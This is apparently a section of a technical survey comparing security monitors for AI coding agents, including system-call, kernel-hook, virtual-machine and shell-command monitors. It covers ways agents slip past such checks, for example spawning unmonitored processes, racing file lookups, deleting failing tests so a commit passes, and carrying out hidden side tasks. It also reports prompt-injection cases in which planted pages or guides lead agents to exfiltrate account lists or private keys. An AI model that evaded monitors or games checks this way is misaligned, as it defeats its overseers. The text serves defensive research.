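Monitors outside a program fail in their own ways. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes the mistakes made in building Janus, a tool that restricted a program by checking its system calls. A small module in the Linux kernel paused the program at each sensitive call and passed the details to a separate process, which decided whether to allow the call. The program couldn't alter that process's memory, but it could still get Janus to approve actions the policy forbade.

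One cause was that Janus kept its own copy of information the kernel already held. A policy might let a web server accept connections over TCP but not UDP. To enforce such policies, Janus recorded the protocol of each socket (a program's endpoint for network traffic) when the program created it, and checked that record later. Its programmers had overlooked a system call that makes one socket's number refer to another socket, so the record could be out of date. They had long experience with Unix, and several other people had read the code, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. The fix was to get the protocol from the kernel each time.

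File names caused similar trouble. A single file can have many names, because a path can start from the current directory or pass through symbolic links, which are entries that point to other files. The same path can also refer to different files in different processes. Janus at first used its own code to work out which file a path referred to, and got some cases wrong. In the later version, the module called the kernel's function for this, which also removed several hundred lines from the policy engine.

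Even a correct answer can go out of date. Suppose the monitor looks up the name n at time t₁, and the kernel looks it up again at t₂ to carry out the call. The verdict applies to the right file only if

resolve(n, t₁) = resolve(n, t₂)

Another process may change a link, rename a directory, or change the name itself in shared memory between the two lookups. Garfinkel finds a gap in each of three bans that seem to solve the problem with links. Copying the arguments into kernel memory before the check stopped programs from changing them afterwards, but other races remained. Janus also did not support multithreaded programs, whose threads share memory and can interfere with each other's calls.

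Refusing a request can also do harm. Many programs start with administrator rights and then give them up. Garfinkel found several common programs that never check whether the request to give them up succeeded. If a monitor refuses that request, the program keeps running with rights its developer meant it to lose.

### Checks at the kernel's own security hooks

Garfinkel questioned whether the system call was the best place to check, and pointed to Linux Security Modules (LSM), a set of kernel hooks that was then forthcoming. By the time the hook for opening a file runs, the kernel has already copied the name into its own memory and found the file. The hook receives that file, so there is no second lookup for another process to interfere with. A hook for network operations receives the socket, so the monitor doesn't have to record the socket's protocol separately. eBPF programs can attach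 to these hooks and refuse the operation.

Some newer systems still check system calls as they enter the kernel. The monitor in *ClawLess* (2026) intercepts each call there and retrieves file paths from its arguments. A check at that point has to deal with the naming and timing problems that Janus had.

A monitor that uses LSM hooks still needs records of earlier events, because Rule B depends on them. Agent-Warden, Cui and colleagues' tracker that followed data through a chain of processes and files, can store its marks under process numbers. The kernel reuses these numbers, so the tracker has to delete each old entry before its number is reused. In its other mode, the tracker attaches each mark to the kernel's own record of the process or file, so the mark disappears when that record does.

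The same group built a monitor that can block actions, described in *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026). It recognizes a protected file by its identity on the disk instead of its path. In the group's tests, neither renaming a file nor giving it a second name got around a rule.

Checking each process separately can miss a leak. In one of Garfinkel's examples, one process is allowed to read secret data but not to use the network, and a second process has the opposite permissions. The first can pass the data to the second, which can send it over the network, without either process breaking its own rules. To stop this, a monitor has to track data as it moves between processes.

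### System call monitors inside the program

A monitor can also check system calls without being in the kernel. Some tools rewrite a program's machine code so that each system call first jumps to checking code in the same process, which avoids a switch to another process. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) examined two of these tools, zpoline and lazypoline, and found that neither catches every call.

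Both tools load through an environment variable, a setting that a program normally passes on to any program it starts. If a program starts another with no environment variables, the new process runs unmonitored and no warning appears. The researchers first noticed this when one of their own test programs did it by accident. Even when the variable is set, the simple command that lists files makes more than 100 system calls before the checking code loads.

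Their replacement, K23, starts with a separate tracing process that catches system calls from the program's first instruction onward. Once the checking code has loaded, it takes over from the tracer. K23 rewrites only instructions that a trial run has confirmed as real system calls, and a slower kernel mechanism catches any other calls. The tracer also restores the environment variable if a program drops it.

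K23 closes the coverage gaps, but Gómez Moreno and colleagues assume that some other mechanism protects the checking code's memory from tampering by the program. Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues write in *Secpoline* that existing in-process tools either lack such isolation or restrict the monitor's code too severely for complex uses. A product that monitors system calls may therefore run inside the program it monitors, so the shop would have to find out where the checking code runs.

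Gómez Moreno and colleagues did not test LSM hooks, but they warn about eBPF. Its programs run with the kernel's privileges, and attackers have repeatedly bypassed its verifier. A monitor in the kernel also has the whole kernel in its trusted computing base, so it is far from meeting Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely. The agent must not have administrator rights, because an administrator can usually unload the monitor.

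### Rules A and B in the kernel

Rule B is about a file and a connection, and the kernel handles both. A kernel monitor can therefore refuse the sales script's connection to the analytics service if the script has opened customers.csv, and allow it if the script has opened only the product list.

A kernel monitor can't enforce Rule A, because encryption hides the refund amount from the kernel. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) notes that network system calls expose only a numerical address, so its system needs a proxy to get the web address and content of a request. A kernel monitor could block all connections to the refund server, but that would stop every refund.

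A kernel monitor has the same problem with email. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for agent security, says that such a monitor can observe the agent opening a connection and writing data, but not that it is sending an email. The specification ranks the kernel as the hardest place to bypass a monitor, but recommends kernel monitors only as a backstop for monitors with more context. That recommendation is design advice rather than a measured result, but it is consistent with what happens with Rule A.

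### AgentSight's attempt to link the two views

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the missing context without changing the agent. It collects the traffic between the agent and its language model, along with process, file and network events from the kernel. The model traffic is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight captures it with eBPF probes on the encryption and decryption functions in libraries such as OpenSSL.

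AgentSight then looks for system events that a model's reply may have caused. It uses the process tree to find events that belong to the agent, and gives weight to those that follow a reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds. It also looks for details from the reply, such as a file name, that reappear in a system call. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

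In one case study, an agent had to build a software project whose documentation led it to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model rated them as a likely attack because they did not fit the task. In two other case studies, AgentSight revealed an agent stuck repeating a failed search and six agents delaying one another by locking files.

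AgentSight records attacks but doesn't block them, so it did not stop the account list from leaving the machine. Three case studies also can't show how often it misses an attack or raises a false alarm. If a script waits before it acts, its timing no longer helps connect it to the agent, although the process tree still may.

The same kind of probe might let a kernel monitor check Rule A by reading the refund amount before the program encrypts it. But this would work only for programs that use an encryption library the probes cover, and a script can include its own library.

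### How ActPlane's rules work

Zheng and colleagues designed ActPlane after studying 64 projects. In ActPlane, the agent writes what it knows about the project into the rules. A compiler outside the kernel turns the rules into compact tables, and about 1,800 lines of eBPF code apply them.

A rule has a source, a target operation, an effect and a reason, and may also have a condition. The shop could write Rule B roughly like this:

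```
source CUSTOMERS = file "/srv/shop/customers.csv"

rule no-sending-after-read:
  block connect endpoint "*" if CUSTOMERS
    unless target "SHOP-NETWORK"
  because "This process has handled customer data."
```

The first line defines a label, CUSTOMERS, for anything that the file may have influenced. The rule blocks processes with this label from connecting to any address outside the shop's own network. With this rule loaded, the sales script runs as follows:

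1. The harness starts the script. ActPlane recognises the new process as a descendant of the agent.
2. The script opens and reads customers.csv, so its process gets the label.
3. The script saves its summary to disk, and the summary file gets the label too.
4. The script tries to connect to the analytics service. The kernel refuses, and ActPlane passes the reason to the harness, which can show it to the model.
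5. An hour later, the harness opens the summary with its file tool. The harness now has the label, so the kernel refuses its new connection to an outside email server.

The last step closes the gap in which a hook saw only a harmless-looking summary and an email. If L(x) is the set of labels on a process or file x, the labels spread like this:

- p starts a child process q: L(q) ← L(p)
- p reads the file f: L(p) ← L(p) ∪ L(f)
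- p writes to the file f: L(f) ← L(f) ∪ L(p)

Reading and writing can add labels but never remove them. ActPlane doesn't examine the data, so a labelled process can't send even a message unrelated to customers. If the agent's model runs on an outside provider's servers, the rule also blocks the harness's next connection to its model. The shop would have to exempt the provider's address. The provider would then receive whatever customer data the agent reads, and could pass it on through a hosted tool such as web search.

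Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess when a process has collected too many labels. This suggestion seems to conflict with the rule that child processes inherit labels. To enforce a rule like B, the shop would have to ensure that the agent can't use a new process to get rid of the CUSTOMERS label.

### Block, kill and notify

Only the block effect meets the definition of a reference monitor, because it refuses an operation before it happens. The agent can then try something else. The kill effect ends the process just after the operation, so the process can't try another route. Killing a program right after it starts may be soon enough to prevent a commit, but killing a process after it has deleted a file doesn't restore the file.

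The third effect, notify, lets the operation proceed and sends the agent a message. It suits instructions such as regenerating code after a change to a database schema. An agent translated the 607 policies from the study that the operating system could enforce. Of the resulting clauses, 66% used notify, 29% used block and 5% used kill.

Conditions can also depend on the order of events. One rule kills any commit unless the project's tests have passed since the last change to its source files. This prevents an agent from running the tests, editing the code afterwards, and committing the untested changes. ActPlane only checks whether the test program ran and reported success, so an agent can still satisfy the rule by deleting a failing test.

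### Child domains

Letting agents write rules seems to conflict with tamper resistance. ActPlane deals with this by dividing processes into domains, each of which covers one branch of the process tree. If D is a domain, its policy is

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

A child domain inherits every rule of its parent and can add its own, but it can't remove, disable or weaken an inherited one. A privileged process loads the engine and the operator's rules before the agent starts. When an agent later submits a change, a checker in the kernel rejects it if it would weaken an inherited rule, even indirectly. For example, if an inherited rule exempts processes with a certain label, the agent can't create that label for itself.

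The shop could load Rule B this way and let the agent add a rule that restricts a sub-agent to one folder. An attacker who takes over the agent might get it to write useless rules, but Rule B would remain. The guarantee therefore covers only the operator's rules. Zheng and colleagues describe the rules an agent writes while it runs as a way to limit its mistakes, not as protection from a hostile agent.

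### The test on 190 traces

To compare ActPlane with checks on tool calls, Zheng and colleagues selected 38 of the 607 policies, from 15 projects. A coding agent based on GPT-5.5 wrote five traces for each policy. Two followed the policy, though they came close to breaking it or resembled a violation. The other three broke it:

- In the direct trace, a tool call carries out the forbidden action openly.
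- In the script trace, the agent writes a script in one step and runs it in another.
- In the hidden trace, the forbidden action is inside another file whose starting point looks harmless.

This gave 76 compliant traces and 114 violations. The researchers replayed each trace under five systems, then let an agent continue for up to five more steps, and a language model judged the outcome. A system handled a violation correctly if it made the agent aware of the problem so that the agent could try to comply, and it handled a compliant trace correctly if it left the agent alone. Decision compliance is the share of all 190 traces handled correctly. ActPlane handled 86 violations and 58 compliant traces correctly, for a decision compliance of 75.8%.

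| System | Basis for its decisions | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant traces left alone (of 76) | Decision compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | A language model judges each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Tool patterns | Fixed patterns in tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | Data flow between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | Kernel events | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
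| ActPlane | Kernel events, with explanations | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

All five systems performed about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane's advantage came mainly from the script and hidden traces. In hidden traces, the forbidden action happened inside a process that the three systems that check tool calls couldn't observe, so they detected almost none of these violations. ActPlane still detected many of them because the labels followed the action into that process.

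ActPlane also interfered wrongly with 18 of the 76 compliant traces, in 17 cases because the translating agent had written a rule too broadly. Other rules were too narrow and let some violations through. The researchers showed the translating agent the evidence from the 28 violations that ActPlane had mishandled and let it revise the rules once. The revised rules handled 26 of them correctly. This shows that an agent can repair a rule, but the rerun used the same 28 traces, so it doesn't show how well the revised rules would handle new violations.

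### What the explanations contribute

In Garfinkel's work, programs misbehaved when a monitor refused a request they expected to succeed. Agents can have similar trouble, because a kernel normally returns only a short error code. ActPlane also returns the rule's reason, such as an instruction to run the tests before committing. To measure the effect of these explanations, Zheng and colleagues ran the same kernel engine without them.

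Without explanations, the number of violations handled correctly fell from 86 to 27 of 114, although ActPlane detected nearly as many violations (about 88 with explanations and 86 without). After a detection, the agent moved towards compliance in 97.7% of cases with an explanation and 31.4% without one.

The drop is partly due to the scoring, because the judge credited an intervention only if the agent became aware of the violation. A block that stopped the action but left the agent confused could therefore count as a failure. Rules that only notify the agent also have little effect without a message. For Rule B, the shop cares more about whether customer data leaves the machine than about whether the agent understands why it can't send it. Detection is a closer measure of that, though both measures include violations that ActPlane reported but didn't block.

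Explanations also have drawbacks. Without them, wrongful interventions fell from 18 to 1, probably because most of the 18 were messages that steered an agent away from permitted work. A detailed explanation can also give useful information to an attacker who controls the agent, as a gateway's refusals can.

### How far the results apply

Zheng and colleagues built this benchmark to test indirect paths, and two of the three violations for each policy take an indirect path. The gap between ActPlane's 75.8% and the other systems' 45% to 54% therefore depends on that proportion. An agent without a shell, such as the shop's original support agent, has far fewer ways to produce script or hidden violations, so ActPlane would probably help it much less.

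Using a model as the judge is less worrying. In the main test, Qwen3.6-27B served as the agent, the prompt filter and the judge, which could have introduced a shared bias. But people reviewed 50 random judgements, as well as every case the judge had flagged for a second look, and agreed with them all. In a repeat of the test with a DeepSeek model, ActPlane scored 77.4% and the systems kept the same ranking.

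A bigger limitation is that many rules name a command. In the translation of the 607 policies, 60% of the hooks were for running a program. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against running git doesn't cover a different program that does the same job. The other program still has to write files and make connections, so a rule about those effects would be harder to avoid. Rule B is harder to avoid because it names a file and a class of addresses, and applies to any program the agent uses.

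ActPlane did less well on the compliance part of OctoBench, a benchmark of complete coding tasks. On 21 tasks selected because they included something the operating system could check, compliance scores rose by only 2.8 points over an agent with no enforcement, while scores for the user's specific requests rose by 9.9 points and those for implementation and testing rose by 9.7.

Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 361 workplace tasks from OpenAgentSafety in which an agent is asked to do something unsafe. Without protection, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped the unsafe behavior in 78 of them, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the unprotected agent had behaved safely. A model had written the rules in advance from the task descriptions, which often named the dangerous file or command. The test therefore provides little evidence of how ActPlane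 would handle instructions that an attacker hides in a web page.

In some of the 28 tasks that ActPlane missed, the harm was in a chat message or the content of a file. In others, the agent changed a database or uploaded a file inside a separate service. An oversized refund is the same kind of action as those in the second group, because it takes effect on a separate server.

### Connections that are already open

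Cui and colleagues tested ActPlane against 19 security properties that they had chosen for ContractWarden. ActPlane passed nine, failed three and partially met four. It did not support two, and it handled the last too differently for a direct comparison. ContractWarden passed all 19 in 30 runs each. The comparison is not neutral, because the properties came from ContractWarden's threat model and ActPlane had only one run per property.

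One of the gaps matters a lot for Rule B. ActPlane checks a process when it opens a connection but not when it sends data over a connection that is already open. If the agent's harness connects to an outside email server before it reads customers.csv, the kernel may let it send the data. ContractWarden covers this case because it checks each time a process sends data.

ContractWarden's no_egress setting is very close to Rule B. A process may read a protected file but can't use the network afterwards, and the restriction spreads to other processes through files, pipes and some local sockets. A person has to confirm the setting for every protected file before the task begins. The prototype can't make exceptions for particular destinations, so if the shop put its whole harness under this setting, the agent would lose contact with a model hosted elsewhere as soon as it read the customer file.

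## Can an outside monitor wait to see what an action does before allowing it?

Hooks, gateways and kernel monitors normally decide whether to allow an action before it runs. For a monitor outside the harness, that is often too early to tell what the action will do. Hempel and colleagues give an example involving the scripts that git runs at each commit. An agent is setting up a software project using a guide from the web, and one step is to install such a script, as it is in many honest guides. But an attacker wrote this guide, and at the next commit the script will try to send out the user's private key.

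In both cases, the monitor observes the agent writing a script to disk with content from an untrusted page. If it refuses all these writes, it breaks many ordinary installations. If it allows them, the attacker's script stays in the project, even if a later check stops the key from leaking. The monitor can distinguish the two cases only when the script runs. Hempel and colleagues therefore designed Kairos, their monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, to hold the write, let the agent continue as if the write had succeeded, and decide later whether to allow it.

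### Why holding enforces more rules than halting

A monitor that can only allow an action or halt the program can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose violations no later event can repair. Ligatti studied a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress an action and insert it later.

Suppose the shop requires an entry in its accounts after every refund. A refund violates this rule until the entry is made. A monitor that can only allow or halt must either stop the refund, which also stops agents that would have made the entry, or allow it and risk the agent finishing without making one. A monitor that can hold actions can report to the agent that the refund went through, wait for the entry, and then release both.

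Ligatti turns this into a general method. Let τ be the actions released so far, σ the actions on hold, and a the agent's next action. Let P be true of a trace that satisfies the rule. The monitor then does the following:

- If P(τσa) is true, it releases σ and then a.
- If P(τσa) is false, it adds a to the actions on hold.

The trace seen from outside therefore ends up satisfying the rule. If every run ends, this method can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a finished trace, provided doing nothing satisfies the rule. If runs may go on forever, it can enforce fewer rules, but still more than the safety properties alone.

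A monitor can wait this way only if the program can continue without the real results of its actions. Ligatti gives the example of an email that needs a reply. The monitor cannot pretend to send it, wait to see what the program does with the reply, and then take the email back. In later lecture slides, Ligatti calls unlimited postponement "normally unrealistic" and notes that even a program that reads some input and prints it falls outside the model.

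*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) analyses monitors that must return a result for every action. These monitors can still enforce every safety property and some others. How much a monitor can gain by waiting depends on which results the agent can proceed without.

### How Kairos holds files and requests

Kairos runs an unmodified coding agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent works on a layered view of the project folder. The real folder stays on the host as the read-only bottom layer, and all changes go into an upper layer. A firewall sends all outgoing network traffic to a decrypting proxy on the host. Kairos can release, refuse or defer an effect, and how it defers one depends on the effect.

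| Effect | What Kairos does if it has no verdict yet |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a project file | Keeps the change in the upper layer, where the agent can use it |
| A request that changes something elsewhere, such as posting a message | Holds the request at the proxy and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| A request that fetches content | Gets a verdict before sending it, because the agent needs the answer |

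With the malicious guide, this works as follows:

1. The agent writes the git script. Kairos cannot trace its content to a trusted source, so it defers the write and keeps the script in the upper layer.
2. The agent continues and makes a commit, and git runs the script.
3. The script tries to send the private key to the attacker. The policy forbids this, so Kairos refuses the request.
4. A decision oracle, which is a language model by default but can be a person, reviews the deferred write together with what the script did. It rejects the write, and Kairos discards the upper layer. The real project folder never contained the script.

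Discarding the layer restores the files but doesn't change the agent's conversation, which may still contain a stand-in reply to a request that Kairos never sent. Rewinding the conversation would require access to the agent's context, which a monitor outside a closed-source agent doesn't have. Kairos instead sends the agent a list of the effects that did not happen, with an instruction to continue with the rest of the task.

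The prototype can keep only one group of held effects open at a time. It has to settle that group before it can hold another effect or send a request that changes something elsewhere, and when the task ends. If the shop's agent ran in Kairos with a refund on hold, it could not email the customer about the refund until Kairos had decided whether to allow the refund. This prevents an email about a refund that never happened, but it limits how long Kairos can wait.

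### Confinement and authorization

Hempel and colleagues separate two properties. The first, confinement, consists of three guarantees:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile and the oracle makes bad decisions. They require that the virtual machine has no other exits and that the host and the monitor work correctly. The model's provider must also not be working with the attacker, because Kairos lets traffic to the provider through.

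Confinement doesn't determine which effects the monitor should release, and a monitor that released everything would satisfy all three guarantees. Choosing the right effects is authorization. For each effect, the policy asks three questions in order:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid the effect? If so, Kairos refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as an email's recipient or the command to run, come from a trusted source? The body of an email may contain untrusted text, but its recipient must not come from that text.
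3. May data this sensitive go to this destination?

Kairos releases the effect if the answers to the last two questions are both yes. Otherwise it defers to the oracle, which compares the effect with the user's task. The oracle cannot override a refusal by the policy, and Kairos treats an unreadable answer from the oracle as a refusal.

Authorization depends on much stronger assumptions than confinement. To answer the second question, Kairos compares each steering value with the values it has recorded from trusted sources, ignoring capitalization and spacing. For the third, it searches the outgoing data for pieces of sensitive content. An attacker's value passes if it matches a trusted one, and sensitive data passes if the agent has changed it so much that the search no longer finds a match.

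This matters for Rule B if the shop's sales script uploads only a total computed from customers.csv, because that total may not appear anywhere in the file. Kairos would still defer the upload if the policy didn't name the analytics service. But if the shop had approved the service for public data, Kairos might release the upload. ActPlane would still block it, because its labels follow the process that read the file.

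### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated applications, such as banking, with 97 user tasks and 629 cases in which planted text is meant to redirect the agent. Hempel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the oracle. They compared Kairos with Progent, which enforces a tool policy that a language model derives from the task, and CaMeL, which turns the task into a fixed program before the agent reads any untrusted data.

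| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Kairos scored slightly higher than the undefended agent on tasks without an attack. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so this is best read as no measurable loss in performance.

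They also tested a strict version that refused everything Kairos would normally defer. Its attack success rate did not differ measurably from that of the full system, but it completed only 42.7% of tasks without an attack and 34.7% under attack. In these tests, the policy therefore provided the security, while deferral and the oracle let the agent complete more tasks. When there was no attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the oracle wrongly refused only one of the rest.

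However, these figures do not measure how well Kairos decides from the edge of a virtual machine. AgentDojo's tools are simulated objects inside the benchmark, so there was no boundary to monitor. An adapter gave Kairos the name and arguments of each tool call, and the policy listed which tools were reversible and which argument gave the destination. Kairos therefore had roughly the same information as a hook. In a real deployment, it observes file operations and web requests, so the policy can express fewer rules and has to leave more decisions to the oracle.

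The approach weakens on two harder benchmarks. One of them, AgentDyn, has open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers what to do along the way. Kairos reduced successful attacks there from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%. Each hold can keep back something that a later step needs. Tasks that continued past one hold kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Each approval covers only one effect, so Kairos may have to defer repeatedly when later effects use the same untrusted value.

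In AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. Attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases with the defence and 52.4% without one. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The attacker could see only whether an attack worked, and one who knew the oracle's model and its input might do better.

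### Tether and the three-command example

Kairos can wait through many steps of an agent's work. Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, waits only while a single shell command runs. Its purpose is to find out what the command does, which its text may not reveal. For each command, Tether takes these steps:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and traces its system calls.
2. A proxy holds each outgoing request and records its destination and content.
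3. Tether translates the system calls and requests into a short list of abstract actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. There are 11 kinds.
4. A policy written in Lean, the language that Agenra's core also uses, checks these actions against labels on files and on the agent's context.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the file changes to the real system. Otherwise it discards them.

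While the command is still running, the proxy asks for a verdict based on everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops the request. If the command breaks a rule later, Tether can still discard the file changes, but it can't recall a forwarded request.

In the main example from Sistla and colleagues, a company has a sensitive inventory, servers.csv, and a harmless status report, report.txt. The agent may read the inventory and may upload the report to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the machine. The agent proposes three commands:

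| Command | Verdict | Label of report.txt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload report.txt | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy servers.csv over report.txt | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload report.txt | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, but Tether can distinguish them because the copy in the second command gave the report the inventory's label. If σ(f) is the label on the content of a file f, loc(d) the label of the folder that contains d, and ⊔ the stricter of two labels, copying s to d has the effect

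σ(d) ← σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)

The label carries over however many files the data passes through. AWS's Dogwood would need a separate pattern for each chain of copies, because it keeps a record of events but no labels on files. With m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k copies, Sistla and colleagues count

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns, and a longer chain would match none of them.

Copying a file doesn't put its contents into the agent's context, so the agent can still upload unrelated public files afterwards. This is close to the looser version of Rule B that the shop wanted. But if a command prints the customer file, Tether raises the label of the whole context, and the policy treats anything the agent sends after that as possibly sensitive.

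Like ActPlane, Tether treats every file a script writes as containing data from every file the script has already read, even if the script wrote only a fixed line of text.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues proved that their 24-rule policy has seven general properties, which hold for sequences of actions of any length. One is that an agent can't gain administrator rights after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data. A language model helped write the proofs, and the proof assistant Lean checked them.

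The proofs concern abstract actions, so they are useful only if Tether translates system calls correctly. To test this, the researchers generated random workflows whose correct translation they knew, and ran an attacking agent against Tether on ten tasks. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the first version and 0% against the third. One of the errors the researchers fixed was that Tether did not track hard links, which are additional names for the same file.

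### What Tether's perfect score includes

Sistla and colleagues replayed trajectories, which are recordings of an agent's work on a task, from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering on production-like servers. In the adversarial trajectories, the agent pursues a harmful side task alongside its main one. They compared Tether with Claude Code's automatic mode, which uses a language model to judge actions. They tested that mode in its default form and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

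| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Honest trajectories blocked | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Honest trajectories blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Automatic mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Automatic mode with policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

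Tether blocked every attack in the table, including those inside scripts, which automatic mode couldn't detect from the command line. On LinuxArena, though, automatic mode with the policy missed only two attacks and blocked a third as many honest trajectories as Tether did.

The table includes only trajectories that were in scope, meaning that Tether could trace every action and had a model of what it meant. The researchers first excluded trajectories that they could not replay, for example because they could not emulate an outside service. They describe the remaining out-of-scope trajectories in percentages, without counts:

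- 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgement about content. In such a case, an agent might put malicious code into a file that it was allowed to edit.
- A further 36.3% and 71.5% used background processes or databases. Tether can't follow data through these, but a stricter policy could block them altogether or ask the user.

It is unclear whether these are shares of all the trajectories that could be replayed or only of those left out of the table. If they are shares of all of them, the 100% score applies to about a third of MonitoringBenchHonest and less than a tenth of LinuxArena. Either way, attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges were out of scope. The score is good evidence that Tether enforces its rules even when an attack runs through scripts and chains of files, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks Tether would stop in general.

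The false alarm rates may also be optimistic. A language model wrote and revised the policy in several rounds, and the researchers used traces from the benchmarks to find rules that needed improvement, though they set each task's labels without using information about the side tasks. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not asked for, and 7 involved outside hosts that it had not named. The other 17 came from reads of sensitive files, for instance when a search went through every file on the disk. Tether can't determine from system calls whether the agent used anything the search read.

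Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one trajectory in a thousand were an attack, Tether's overall rate of 4.7% would lead it to block more than 40 honest trajectories for each attack it blocked. The replays also can't show how an agent would respond to a block, so it's unclear how much honest work would fail.

### Effects that a monitor can't hold

Waiting doesn't help with requests that fetch information, such as web searches, even though these can leak data. The agent needs the answer for its next step, so Kairos has to decide whether to allow the request before any later evidence is available.

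An agent working with a database often reads some rows, chooses what to change, and then reads the result. A monitor can hold the change, but the next query will then return the old rows. Once the monitor releases the change, discarding a file layer on the agent's machine doesn't undo it. Sistla and colleagues' stricter policy therefore blocks connections to database services, which is safe but rules out a good deal of ordinary software work.

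Background processes are a problem mainly for Tether, which stops tracing when the main command exits. It pauses any processes still running, and the policy can then resume or terminate them. Tether no longer monitors the ones that resume. Kairos still covers background processes that run inside its virtual machine, because their effects have to cross the same boundary. Neither system can hold back what a service on another machine does after receiving a request.

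*TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system with the same limit, although its aim is speed. The system runs an agent's tool calls early in a sandbox and keeps the results only if they prove valid. It stops running ahead at any call that accesses something outside the processes it is tracing.

For remote data, a monitor can try out the action on a model instead. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a system called Sentinel represents the relevant facts as a graph G. It makes a temporary copy, applies the proposed changes M, and checks its rules on the result:

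G′ = Apply(Fork(G), M)

Each check finds that a rule holds, that the action violates it, or that the graph lacks the information to tell. The shop could use such a graph, without contacting the refund service, to check whether an order has already been refunded. But Sentinel tests a prediction of the action's effects, whereas Kairos and Tether observe what a program does when it runs. If a colleague has just refunded the order and the graph doesn't show it yet, the check will pass and the customer will get the money twice.

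## How much delay does each placement add, and what happens when the monitor fails?

Monitors were originally put inside the program partly for speed, because a program might trigger a check thousands of times a second. An agent makes tool calls much less often. Zheng and colleagues put a single turn of the model at 2 to 10 seconds, while a switch between processes takes microseconds. Speed is therefore a very weak reason to put a tool-call monitor inside the harness. The speed argument still applies to a monitor that has to check every memory write, as SASI's x86 version did.

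### What the measurements include

The published delays can't be ranked directly because they cover different parts of the process. Some researchers timed only the decision. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents on a local machine, reports an average of 0.198 ms over nine test cases. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) ran each of its checks 10,000 times with a mock model. The remote gateway in *aiAuthZ* takes at most 0.03 ms to evaluate its policy and write two database records, excluding the network trip to the gateway. The paper compares this with 53 ms for a system that looks up each authorisation in a cloud registry.

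*CATP* (2026) timed complete hooks in Claude Code and Codex, with a stub instead of a model supplying the tool calls. The hooks added about 85 ms per call, more than 400 times AgentWall's average. The 85 ms covers loading and evaluating the policy, then flushing a description of the action and an audit entry to disk.

*Cartograph* (2026) compared an MCP gateway with direct calls to the same tool server. The gateway added 5 ms, or 0.8%, but both totals included about 400 ms to start a process and 250 ms for MCP's opening exchange. If the server were already running, the same 5 ms would be a larger share of a shorter call. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a controller called HCP added about 0.3 ms to a file copy that took 2.28 ms without it. On an operation that took about 33 ms, any added delay was too small to distinguish from the normal variation between runs.

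Zheng and colleagues timed ActPlane, their kernel monitor, on single system calls and on two longer jobs. One job replayed 68 tool actions by an agent, and the other compiled the Linux kernel. No rule fired in these runs, so the timings don't include the delay from blocking an action and explaining why.

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos, which sits at the edge of a virtual machine, in three runs of 200 rounds of file operations. Each round created, wrote, flushed to disk, read and deleted a 4 KB file, and Kairos added 9.62 ms per round. They divided this by five to get an average of 1.9 ms per operation, which may not be accurate for a job that mostly reads.

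| Monitor | What the researchers timed | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| *Autonomous Topology Mutation* | One check in isolation, mean | 0.1 to 0.25 ms |
| *AgentWall* | Decision only, mean of nine cases | 0.2 ms |
| *CATP*, hooks in Claude Code and Codex | Policy loading, decision and records on disk, median | 85 ms per tool call |
| *aiAuthZ*, remote gateway | Decision only, no network trip | 0.006 to 0.03 ms |
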